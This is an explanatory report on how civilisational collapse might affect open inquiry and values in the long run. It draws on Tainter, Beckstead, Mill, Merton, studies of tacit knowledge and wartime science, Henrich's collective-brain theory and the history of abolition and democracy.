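# Collapse, Stasis and the Survival of Open Inquiry

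## What collapse, stasis and open inquiry mean

Civilisational collapse is the rapid loss of much of a society's population, political order or economic life. Archaeologists and historians have long studied why it happened to the Western Roman Empire, the Maya cities and the palaces of Bronze Age Greece. More recently, a smaller group, mostly philosophers and economists, has asked how a collapse today would affect the very long run. They ask, in part, whether people who rebuilt civilisation after a collapse would still be free to question things. They also ask whether losing that freedom through collapse is a bigger worry than civilisation continuing unbroken while its values stop changing.

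The answer depends a good deal on definitions, because writers apply "collapse" to events whose death tolls differ more than twentyfold, and a society can rebuild its factories without restoring its freedoms.

### What counts as a collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) defines collapse as a political process, "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". He uses "complexity" to mean the size of a society, the number and variety of its parts and specialised roles, and the means of holding them together. Hunter-gatherer societies have a few dozen social roles at most, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. "Established" means that the complexity had lasted more than one or two generations, so Tainter excludes the break-up of Charlemagne's empire, which he regards as a failed attempt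 at empire building. "Rapid" means within a few decades. He calls slower or milder losses "weakness and decline".

Tainter's definition of collapse does not include deaths, although he finds that population usually falls steeply during one. In Mycenaean Greece the number of occupied settlements dropped from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 40 in the eleventh, and writing disappeared.

Longtermists, who think people today should weigh the far future very heavily in their decisions, sometimes define collapse by deaths instead, as the death of 90% of the world's population. Today that would leave roughly 800 million people, about as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. This threshold is precise, but it leaves out how the survivors live and who rules them.

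Nick Beckstead's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (GiveWell, 2015) also sorts catastrophes by deaths, but with a far lower threshold. A "level 1" event is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a "level 2" event ends in human extinction. Beckstead avoided the more familiar terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" because people often define them by their long-run consequences, and he wanted to find out whether a level 1 event has bad long-run consequences.

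These definitions sort the same events quite differently:

| Event | Loss of complexity | 90% dead | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mycenaean Greece after 1200 BC | Yes | Nearly, within Greece | No |
| Western Roman Empire, fifth century | Yes | No | No |
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | No | No | Borderline (75–200 million dead) |
| Pandemic today, 300 million dead | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| Pandemic today, 7.5 billion dead | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |

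The fourth row matters most. Three hundred million deaths would be under 4% of the people now alive, about the share of the world's population that the Second World War killed. Such an event could leave nearly every government, university and newspaper intact. An argument that a 90% die-off would wreck modern values therefore does not by itself show that a level 1 event would.

In this report, collapse means a rapid, large loss of population, political order or economic complexity over a wide area, short of human extinction. It leaves out values, since otherwise "collapse makes values worse" would be true by definition. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Civilizational collapse*, last edited in 2023, is stricter and requires the loss to extend across essentially the entire world for an extended period. Longtermists fear that event, but nothing like it has happened, so the stricter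 definition would exclude all the historical evidence. The wider definition includes Rome and Mycenae, but they had neighbours who carried on, and a worldwide collapse would leave none.

A period of troubles means generations of war, poverty or disorder without one decisive collapse. The phrase comes from the British historian Arnold Toynbee. According to E-International Relations' *Clashing Civilizations*, the outbreak of war in 1914 reminded him of the Peloponnesian War between the ancient Greek states, and he set out to discover whether other civilisations had gone through similar "Times of Troubles" and for similar reasons. Toynbee thought Greco-Roman society had lost its creativity during its time of troubles, before the Roman Empire imposed order.

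China does not fit that generalisation easily, because free thought evidently developed there without political order. After the Western Chou dynasty fell in 771 BC, many independent states divided the region and competed for it for more than five centuries. Tainter notes that rival schools of philosophy flourished between 500 and 250 BC, and that Chinese political thought took its classical form during the worst of the breakdown.

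### Open inquiry

Open inquiry is the practice of questioning accepted beliefs in public, together with the norms and institutions that protect people who do it. It needs both norms and institutions, because people who voice unpopular views can lose their friends and jobs even where the law forbids censorship, and public tolerance doesn't stop a secret police from silencing them. Heterodox Academy, which defends open inquiry in higher education, watches for threats such as a lack of due process, restrictive legislation and ideological tests. It also holds that fixing these will not be enough unless people on campus care about free inquiry.

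Unlike most other values, open inquiry helps a society find out when its other values are mistaken. A society that lost its commitment to sexual equality but kept open inquiry would have some chance of recovering that commitment through argument. If it lost open inquiry, it would no longer have that chance, and its remaining errors would be harder to correct.

### Recovering technology and recovering values

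Technological recovery is the return of science, industry and income to their level before a collapse. Values recovery is the return of moral norms and political institutions at least as good as those before the collapse. Most writing on the subject has concentrated on technology. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025), a forum writer who posts as Arepo complains that authors rarely define "recovery" and that very little of the literature covers anything beyond its probability. Arepo's own definition is also purely technological. Under it, a civilisation has recovered once it regains enough technology to cause its own collapse, so a police state could qualify.

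Russia after 1917 is a rough example of technology recovering without open inquiry. War and revolution wrecked its industry. By the late 1930s Soviet industrial output was far above the tsarist level, but the elected parliament and legal opposition press, which had existed precariously since the 1905 revolution, were gone.

The nearest case in the other direction is the Black Death, which killed perhaps 30–60% of Europeans. Colin Rust, a commenter on Beckstead's GiveWell essay, pointed out that it seems to have helped the survivors, as labour became scarce, wages rose, peasants could move, and serfdom all but disappeared in Western Europe. The example is imperfect because income per head also rose, but it does show institutions improving while the population was still depleted.

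Scholars disagree about how far one of the two recoveries can happen without the other. Beckstead asked several scholars whether the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen. The historian David Christian thought that something like industrialisation was essentially inevitable for a species that passes large amounts of knowledge between people and generations, though he warned that few historians would agree. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought industrialisation required an unusual scientific culture, willing to question authority and conventional wisdom, and that without Europe's version of that culture nobody would have built computers or nuclear reactors.

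After a modern collapse, a society without open inquiry could plausibly regain its old level of technology and then find it hard to go further. Mokyr's argument suggests it might never regain that level, but he was describing invention, and the survivors would often be copying from books, ruins and working examples.

### Stagnation and value stasis

Stagnation is a long halt in technological and economic growth. Value stasis is a long period in which a society's moral and political values stop changing, whether or not its technology advances. The Roman Empire between about 100 and 400 AD had stagnation without value stasis. Living standards rose little, if at all, while much of the population abandoned its old gods for Christianity.

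Historical examples of value stasis without stagnation are harder to find, since industrial growth has so far come with rapid changes in norms. But Beckstead describes how a culture hostile to the values of an open society could take permanent root and still reach technological maturity and settle other stars. Stasis is not bad by definition, and freezing excellent values would be fine. The worry is that nobody can be sure their own values are excellent, and a freeze would also preserve any mistakes in them.

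Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. A world government that could never lose power would be one example. Value stasis might become permanent through lock-in, whereas a merely conservative society may keep the same values for five centuries and then change them.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) argue in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that civilisation will probably die out or transform itself rather than stay as it is. If nothing else forces a change, the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against value stasis, because a civilisation could transform its technology and its planet while keeping the same values.

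Values can also change a lot without improving. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term cultural drift for changes in norms that are not guided by selection for what helps a culture last. In *Modern meditations*, an interview in The Generalist, he contrasts the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of the 1700s, which competed under harsh conditions and changed slowly, with a single, rich world culture that changes fast and faces little competition. He thinks this will probably lead to decline, and that falling fertility is the clearest symptom.

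### Why collapse might not matter in the long run

A collapse would be horrific for those who lived through it, but for some years many longtermists thought it mostly did not matter for the far future. They expected humanity to recover eventually from anything short of extinction, with much the same long-run prospects as before. Beckstead associates this view with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, argued that people are adaptable and that enough of them could survive most disasters in stocked bunkers to preserve the species.

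There are decent grounds for the optimism. Baum and colleagues point out that agriculture would be more likely to survive or return quickly because survivors would inherit libraries and high-yielding crops that the first farmers lacked. Many people also share the intuition. Hanson forecasts that the present civilisation will decline and insular religious groups will repopulate the Earth. The newsletter essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this prospect "positively relaxing" next to a one-in-six chance of extinction.

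Let *V* be the value of a good long future, and let *p₁* and *p₂* be the probabilities of a level 1 and a level 2 event. Extinction would destroy all of this value, so the expected loss from level 2 events is *p₂V*. The expected loss from level 1 events is *p₁rV*, where *r* is the average share of the future's value that such an event would destroy. Those who think humanity would recover anyway are in effect assuming that *r* is close to zero.

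The two losses are equal when *r* = *p₂*/*p₁*. If, for illustration, level 1 events were fifty times as likely as extinction, *r* would have to be only 2% for them to matter as much. Beckstead gives no such figures, but he guesses that, leaving AI aside, the total risk from each level is roughly similar, even though he thinks full recovery is significantly more likely than not.

Doubt about values affects *r* because the future could lose value if technology never returned, or if it returned in a worse society. Anyone who thinks technological recovery is nearly certain must base almost the whole case for such a loss on the second possibility. Beckstead takes that possibility seriously because democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and the rise of women's equality are mostly products of the last few centuries. Nobody understands well why these changes happened, so nobody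 can be confident that they would resume after an unprecedented shock.

By the same reasoning, *r* can be negative. If a rebuilt world would probably have better values than ours, the collapse would increase value in the long run, however terrible it was in itself.

*Civilizational collapse* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's typology, which lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as the three main kinds of existential catastrophe. A world that regained its technology but never its freedoms would count as a dystopia, even though a collapse caused it. This classification may be part of why the case has received less attention than it deserves.

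### The two positions

People who most fear collapse tend to think that present values are unusually good and that it took luck to arrive at them. The more easily an outcome could have been different had history gone slightly otherwise, the more contingent it is. A common way to test whether values are contingent is to imagine rerunning history from an earlier point, called a reroll, and ask which values emerge. If most reruns would end in something less free than today's democracies, then a collapse would probably lead to a worse outcome, for instance by weakening open societies relative to authoritarian ones. On this view, catastrophes well short of extinction deserve serious effort to prevent, and long periods of troubles may too.

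Those who fear stasis most point out that every past society was badly wrong about something, and they see no reason to think ours is the exception. Later generations escaped those errors because values kept changing. A collapse would be dreadful, but it would leave many separate groups of survivors and a long time in which some of them might do better. A worldwide lock-in, perhaps under a regime with the technology to enforce its creed, would stop values from changing. People who hold this view can accept that a collapse might well destroy open inquiry for centuries. But they claim it would come back, so they have to explain why a closed society that emerged from the ruins could not make itself permanent.

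## What open inquiry depends on

Whether open inquiry would return after a collapse depends partly on how much of it the collapse had removed. To practise it, people need skills that pass from teacher to pupil, norms for settling disagreements, institutions that can pay them, contact with other scholars, and laws that protect dissenters. A society can lose one of these and keep the others. In Russia in the 1990s, most of the money for science vanished while the law grew more tolerant. In Germany after 1933, the state kept funding universities but drove out many of their best scholars.

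### Mill's case for free discussion

The best-known argument for protecting dissenters is that of the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). He starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Those who silence an opinion treat their own certainty as if it were proof, yet every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. Mill gives four grounds for letting the opinion be heard:

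- It may be true.
- If it is false, it may still contain a part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks.
- If the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a mere prejudice.
- In time they will also lose their grip on what it means, and it will stop affecting how they live.

The last two grounds would apply even to a society that had got everything right. If Mill is correct, even excellent values would slowly lose their meaning if they were frozen, so value stasis is worse than it looks to someone who worries only about freezing mistakes.

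Mill considers the objection that governments often have to act on uncertain opinions, so suppressing a dangerous doctrine is no different from levying a tax that may turn out to be bad. He replies that people may reasonably act on an opinion that has survived open attack, but that they lose this justification once they forbid the attack. His hardest case is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought as wise and gentle as any ruler in history. Marcus restricted inquiry by persecuting the Christians because he feared that his society, already in a deplorable state, would collapse without reverence for the old gods.

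Mill also argues that persecution can defeat truth. The Reformation, he writes, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Christianity spread through the Roman Empire because the persecutions were short and far apart. In his view, truth's only advantage is that people will keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery falls in a lenient period. This is a reason to expect inquiry to recover after most tyrannies, but not under a regime that never has a lenient period.

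English law still punished people for their opinions when Mill wrote. In 1857 a court sentenced a Cornishman, Thomas Pooley, to twenty-one months in prison for offensive words about Christianity, some of which he had written on a gate. Mill nevertheless thought that social stigma silenced far more people than the courts did.

### The norms of science

Mill wrote about discussion in general. The American sociologist Robert Merton asked what rules scientists in particular hold themselves to. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, identified four:

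- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it. It follows that scientific careers should be open to anyone with the talent.
- Communism, in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to everyone, and the discoverer gets recognition but no property. Secrecy breaks this norm.
- Disinterestedness: scientists answer to other experts who can check their work, so they gain little by making false claims. Merton thought this explained the rarity of fraud better than any special honesty among scientists.
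- Organised scepticism: scientists suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, including on subjects that a church or state holds sacred.

These norms can break down under pressure. In 1914 ninety-three eminent German scholars, including the physicist Max Planck, signed a nationalist manifesto, and scientists on both sides then dismissed the enemy's work as biased or incompetent. Merton found some reassurance in this, because accusing someone of national bias makes sense only if people still think science should be free of it. By 1948 Soviet ideologues had gone further. Merton quotes an editorial in a Moscow philosophy journal that described science as "national in form and class in content". Scientists who violate a norm they still believe in can return to it after the war, but the editorial's position left no shared standard to return to.

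Disinterestedness would be vulnerable in another way. If Merton is right that checking by competent rivals keeps scientists honest, a handful of surviving experts would lose that check because nobody could repeat their work, even if each of them remained scrupulous.

Merton claimed that democracy lets science develop most fully, but he called this a provisional assumption because few detailed comparisons of societies existed. He did not claim that science needs democracy. Louis XIV, Peter the Great and two of the Medici all sponsored scientific academies. Mokyr gives a related historical account of Europe's questioning scientific culture.

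### Skills that books do not carry

Much practical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot write it down. Most cyclists could not explain how they stay upright, and laboratory work relies on similar skills. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that bomb design depends so heavily on such knowledge that the world could lose the ability to do it. If all design work stopped for about two generations, the last designers would die without successors, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

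As part of their case, they point out that the first builders badly misjudged the task. The physicist Eugene Wigner told his friend Edward Teller that once the plutonium existed, putting a bomb together would be easy. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, their twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to the book version of the argument in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines did not replace human judgement. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

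The attempts to copy the bomb are less decisive evidence. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article summarising their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Stalin gave the project top priority, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the American project. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But much of the Soviet delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, and both copies eventually worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later builders would know a bomb was possible, that the civilian nuclear industry would keep some of the skills alive, and that a cruder weapon might be much simpler to build. Their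 evidence supports a delay of years for a determined great power, and presumably a far longer one for a poor society that had also lost its nuclear industry.

Weapons designers work in secret, so their case also shows that difficult skills can pass from one generation to the next with very little open inquiry. Open inquiry probably has tacit skills of its own. Refereeing a rival's paper fairly takes practice, and so does running a seminar in which a student can contradict the professor without fear. Survivors with an intact library could read Mill and Merton and still not know how to do either.

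### People, buildings and money

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed German university buildings. Each shock hit some departments hard and spared others, for reasons largely unrelated to how their research would otherwise have developed, so the effects of losing people and losing buildings can be compared. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) found that losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and that the damage persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. The dismissal of star scientists was especially damaging.

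This result is less reassuring about physical destruction than it first appears, for two reasons. First, modern science relies more on expensive equipment than it did then. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) summarises a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output. Second, the bombed German departments recovered in a country that was rebuilding fast and had trading partners to buy instruments from. The loss of scientists could also be worse in a collapse. Many of those Germany dismissed carried on working abroad, so the world lost less than Germany did, but scientists killed in a collapse would be lost to everyone.

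Russian science declined after the end of the Soviet Union because its funding collapsed, even though the scientists survived. *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999. Some scientists earned $7 a month, and some received nothing for long periods. By 1993 the number of researchers in higher education had fallen by about 35%.

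The financier George Soros offered emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary, to basic scientists who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. The rule was so crude that scientists who just met it were very similar to those who just missed it, so *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) could compare the two groups. It found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff, induced many to stay in science and had long-lasting effects. More than 28,000 scientists received grants, which at $500 each comes to only about $14 million.

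According to Ganguli's 2011 draft, the individual grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where other income was scarcer, and discouraged emigration only in Moscow.

A society in trouble could therefore preserve much of its scientific capacity cheaply if it acts while its scientists are still alive and remember how to work. The result is little evidence of what money can do once a generation has gone untrained. It also depended on rich countries outside Russia. A paper by Dezhina and the historian Loren Graham opens with an estimate that foreign sources paid for about half of Russian basic science in 1995. After a worldwide collapse, nobody could send such grants.

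### Contact between scholars

The First World War cut scientists off from one another while leaving most of them alive and in their posts. The Allied and Central powers no longer exchanged journals reliably, conferences stopped or drew scientists from only one camp, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effects using 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war work did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new papers rather than unwilling to cite them.

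Iaria and colleagues measured the loss by comparing fields that had relied on the best foreign work before the war, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on work done at home, such as American biology. After 1914, the output of American biochemists fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists. Scientists who lost access to the enemy's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Those who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3%.

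War disrupts science in many other ways, but the results held when Iaria and colleagues controlled for war deaths, checked thousands of obituaries to see whether the affected scientists had died at a higher rate, and excluded chemists, whom governments had put to work on weapons. A 30% fall is large for a shock that left the laboratories standing, and scientists caused part of it themselves by choosing to impose the boycott.

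The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich has a more general theory of why contact matters, which he calls the collective brain in *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. People invent and remember as groups, so a larger and better-connected population can maintain more know-how, even though each person is no cleverer.

His example is the Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of north-west Greenland, who lost contact with other Inuit. According to *Introducing the North Water*, the Inughuit had no bows and arrows, fishing spears or kayaks when outsiders reached them in the 1810s. An explorer counted only 140 of them in the 1850s. In the 1860s about sixteen Inuit arrived from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada. *Living in an oasis* traces their journey to a man named Qillarsuaq, who had killed two people and fled north. The newcomers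 taught the Inughuit to make all three again.

Isolation may not be the whole explanation. The climate had cooled, and *Life around the North Water ecosystem* links the end of kayak-building to isolation and a shrinking population but also notes that kayaks needed wood, which was scarce in the region. But one of the migrants told the ethnographer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that they had also taught the Inughuit to build snow houses with long entrance tunnels, which need only snow. He was an old man praising his own people, but if he was right, the Inughuit had lost knowledge as well as materials, and a very small group of visitors was able to restore in a few years what the Inughuit had not reinvented for generations.

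Henrich's better-known example, Tasmania, is more doubtful. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago, and Henrich argued that its people then lost complex tools because too few of them remained to keep up the skills. In his model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying usually falls short, by an amount *α* that is larger for harder skills, while luck and experiment spread the results by an amount *β*. With *N* learners, average skill changes each generation by

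Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577)

In the model, a skill declines once *N*, the number of people who learn it from one another, falls below e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). Harder skills have a higher *α*/*β* and need far more learners. The threshold is about 620 people when *α*/*β* = 7 and about 4,500 when it is 9. Because *N* counts only the people who share a skill, a collapse would threaten a craft with a few dozen masters long before it threatened farming.

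Critics have disputed both the history and the mathematics. A review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on making more complex things, including canoes. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports the objection that the threshold may be an artefact of assumptions about how skill is distributed and how reliably learners identify the best teacher. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that population matters much less when complexity is defined differently.

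Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) support Henrich in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. Across 40 farming and herding groups, they found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Population size probably matters, but a sharp threshold is unproven. The evidence that contact with others matters is stronger, because the Inughuit and the scientists of 1914 both suffered when they lost it.

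### Useful research without open inquiry

Papers, citations and patents measure research, not whether people may question what their rulers believe. A country can produce plenty of research while its government forbids such questioning, as the Soviet Union did. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe the Soviet scientific establishment as one of the largest in the world, with world-class strength in theoretical physics and mathematics. But Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad, censors often cut the foreign articles that scientists ordered, and the state suppressed some fields for ideological reasons.

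Genetics suffered most. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, denied that genes existed and claimed that crops could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. In 1940 the secret police arrested his most distinguished opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his views. Universities then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics. Lysenko kept much of his power until the mid-1960s.

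In 1949 Soviet officials planned a similar campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics, but dropped it, reportedly because the physicists building the atomic bomb explained that the bomb depended on both. Soviet physicists won Nobel Prizes in 1958 and 1962. They could criticise one another's equations as freely as anyone, as long as they did not challenge the party. They kept much of Merton's organised scepticism within their field, but they did not have open inquiry in Mill's sense.

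A hard-pressed society that drops the freedom to ask questions may also lose research it needs. The Soviet Union went through a famine in 1946–47 and outlawed the science of crop breeding the following year. Physics probably fared better because everyone can see when a bomb fails to explode, whereas a bad farming method fails slowly and its promoters can blame the weather or saboteurs. Merton noticed that most people cannot tell a genuine scientific claim from a false one that sounds scientific, and the same is true of rulers. Without people who are free to contradict them, rulers will sometimes throw away useful research.

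The second half is more plausible, but whether it holds depends on the kind of pressure a society is under. Rulers who fear for their survival have a motive to silence critics, as Marcus Aurelius did. Hanson goes further and expects the cultures that outlast ours to discard truth-seeking. In the 1990s, Russia was desperately poor and neglected its laboratories, but its scientists were freer to travel and deal with foreigners than they had been under the Soviet system. Poverty alone did not close inquiry there, since the government had no official creed to defend.

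Mill thought Europe owed its progress to three short periods when people had thrown off an old intellectual authority and no new one had yet replaced it. These were the years after the Reformation, the later eighteenth century, and the Germany of Goethe and Fichte. A collapse might create another such period, but it might also bring to power a frightened ruler who would end it.

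## The argument that collapse would leave worse values

A frightened ruler is only one of the ways in which a collapse could produce a closed society. Beckstead lists several others in his GiveWell essay. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who works on reducing suffering, had already argued along similar lines in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), and the philosopher William MacAskill did so later in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Together they make a case with four premises:

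1. Present values are unusually good. Beckstead knows of no earlier period with comparable progress in tolerance, equality and freedom from violence.
2. These values are contingent. MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic than a reroll of history would probably make it.
3. A collapse would reroll or degrade them. Tomasik calls a severe catastrophe a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which a society develops. MacAskill expects survivors to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas.
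4. The damage would last. Beckstead fears that a culture hostile to open society could take root permanently.

The argument needs all four premises. If present values are only average, the values that emerge after a collapse are as likely to be better as worse. If present values are excellent but industrial societies always arrive at them, a society that recovered from collapse would arrive at them again.

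### How a catastrophe could do the damage

Beckstead first supposes that science needs enough scientists with tacit knowledge of innovative work, enough gifted students to absorb it, innovators who can turn discoveries into technology, and institutions to support them. Only a limited number of places are strong in all of these. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades or return the world to a pre-industrial rate of discovery.

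A long stall would bring its own dangers. People could keep using and spreading existing weapons after invention had mostly stopped, so another disaster might strike while humanity was weak. They might burn the remaining fossil fuels before finding replacements. An authoritarian regime might take power in the meantime and use advanced technology to keep it.

Beckstead applies the same reasoning to social progress, which he suggests may even depend on scientific culture and be just as fragile. If a catastrophe ruined the main open societies, authoritarian states would be relatively stronger, and wars between states might become common again. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War, and a violent world with better technology could run more dangerous programmes. Such a world would also have fewer careful people to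 make irreversible decisions, such as how to build a superintelligent AI or whether to re-engineer the climate.

He compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees. If it lost 40% of its branches and survived, the owner couldn't be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood. This is a good reason to doubt that history would replay itself, but it supports pessimism only if the sapling was on course to become a redwood. An owner who had no idea whether it would grow straight or crooked would have no reason to think that losing branches made crookedness more likely.

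### Whether present values are unusually good

People judge their own values by those same values, so it is not surprising that they approve of them. The forum writer OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, remarks that the Romans probably congratulated themselves on their moral progress too. OscarD still thinks the argument for moral progress is strong enough to overcome this doubt, but does not explain the argument.

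One way to judge whether values have improved is to look for a standard that other ages shared. Slaves in many periods ran away or revolted, including the tens of thousands who followed Spartacus in the 70s BC, when no surviving Roman writer called for abolition. Most people have not wanted their rulers to kill, rob or torture them, whatever their culture officially approved. By that standard, the end of legal slavery and the fall in violence are improvements that people in any age could recognise. Religious tolerance is harder to defend this way, because a devout medieval bishop would have thought it a danger to souls, although heretics would have disagreed.

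Some people Beckstead consulted took the opposite view, that modern civilisation may have done net harm through its effects on the environment, inequality, traditional cultures and animals. He answers that it has clearly done more good than harm, and that people could correct many of these faults with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. Animals are probably the hardest case for him, because farms now kill tens of billions of them a year. If that is a grave wrong, present society is worse than any earlier one in at least that respect.

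Present practice also falls well short of the values that Beckstead praises. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from V-Dem, a research project that rates political institutions around the world, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of people lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, which combine free elections with checks on the executive and equal civil liberties. Freedom of expression, the part of democracy closest to open inquiry, was deteriorating in 44 countries and improving in 11.

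Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote in an added commentary that some of the report's conclusions are overstated. They object that weighting countries by population lets a few very populous countries drive the trend, and that the cutoffs between categories are arbitrary. Between 2024 and 2025 the average country's score for liberal democracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and in 175 of 179 countries the change was not statistically significant. India illustrates both objections. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion between 2016 and 2025, mostly because India, with 1.4 billion people, crossed a single threshold.

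Even by the gloomier figures, the world is far more democratic than it was in 1900, when New Zealand was the only country where women could vote in national elections. But the figures both support and weaken MacAskill's argument. If democracy can retreat this far without a collapse, it is probably quite contingent, but if three-quarters of humanity already live without it, there is less of it for a collapse to destroy.

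### Abolition and the wealth of nations

Abolition is a good test of contingency because slavery had existed in most complex societies for thousands of years before anyone organised a mass campaign to end it. By the middle of the eighteenth century many Britons disapproved of slavery, but they treated it as a regrettable fact about distant colonies. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the quarrel with the American colonies changed this. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy for talking about liberty while profiting from slaves, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way for reformers to show their own virtue and restore the nation's.

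Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, and in 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the London committee that organised the campaign. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Without the American war, disapproval might have remained private for much longer. If the British government had still ruled Virginia and the Carolinas, it would also have had many more planters to placate.

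Other abolitions began at about the same time. Vermont's constitution of 1777 banned adult slavery, Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves in a revolt that began in 1791. But the American and British campaigners shared Quaker networks, and the revolt in Saint-Domingue followed a revolution in France, so these were not independent cases. After 1807 Britain used its navy and treaties to press other states to give up the slave trade, and nobody can know what those states would have done otherwise.

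Industrialisation raises the same difficulty. The forum post *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) discusses a talk in which Karim Jebari pointed out that many societies invented farming independently but only one industrialised, and inferred that industrialisation owed more to luck. MichaelA replies that industry may have spread too fast for any other society to invent it independently. If so, a single origin is weak evidence of luck, both for industrialisation and for abolition.

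Societies have also gone back on abolition. Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after the revolutionaries had abolished it. In the 1940s Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both industrial powers, exploited millions of forced labourers. Tomasik doubts that slavery would have lasted forever if the South had won the American Civil War, but he thinks conditions today would probably be somewhat worse. The history supports roughly that much, since abolition could probably have come at a different time, but it is much less clear whether it might never have come at all.

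Modernisation theory gives a reason to expect good values to return. It holds that economic development leads to participatory government, because industry creates educated, urban people whom rulers cannot easily ignore. If that is right, a society that recovered its technology would eventually recover its democracy. South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory, since both industrialised under authoritarian governments and then became democracies. But Germany was already industrialised when it became a dictatorship in 1933, and China has industrialised without becoming a democracy.

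V-Dem's figures are also evidence against a strong version of the theory. When countries are weighted by the size of their economies, the world's liberal democracy score peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by more than 36%, although the world has grown much richer. Part of the fall reflects China's growing share of the world economy, but the theory predicts that China's growth would have made it democratic.

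### How often people have governed by consent

Democracy in a looser sense has arisen many times. In *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020), Ahmed and the political scientist David Stasavage argue that ruling jointly with a council evolved independently in a large fraction of human societies. They reason that a ruler who can't tell how much each farm could yield doesn't know how much to demand from it. A council of people who do know can help him raise revenue, and in return they get a say in policy. When Ahmed and Stasavage tested this, they found that councils were more common where farmland quality varied more from place to place.

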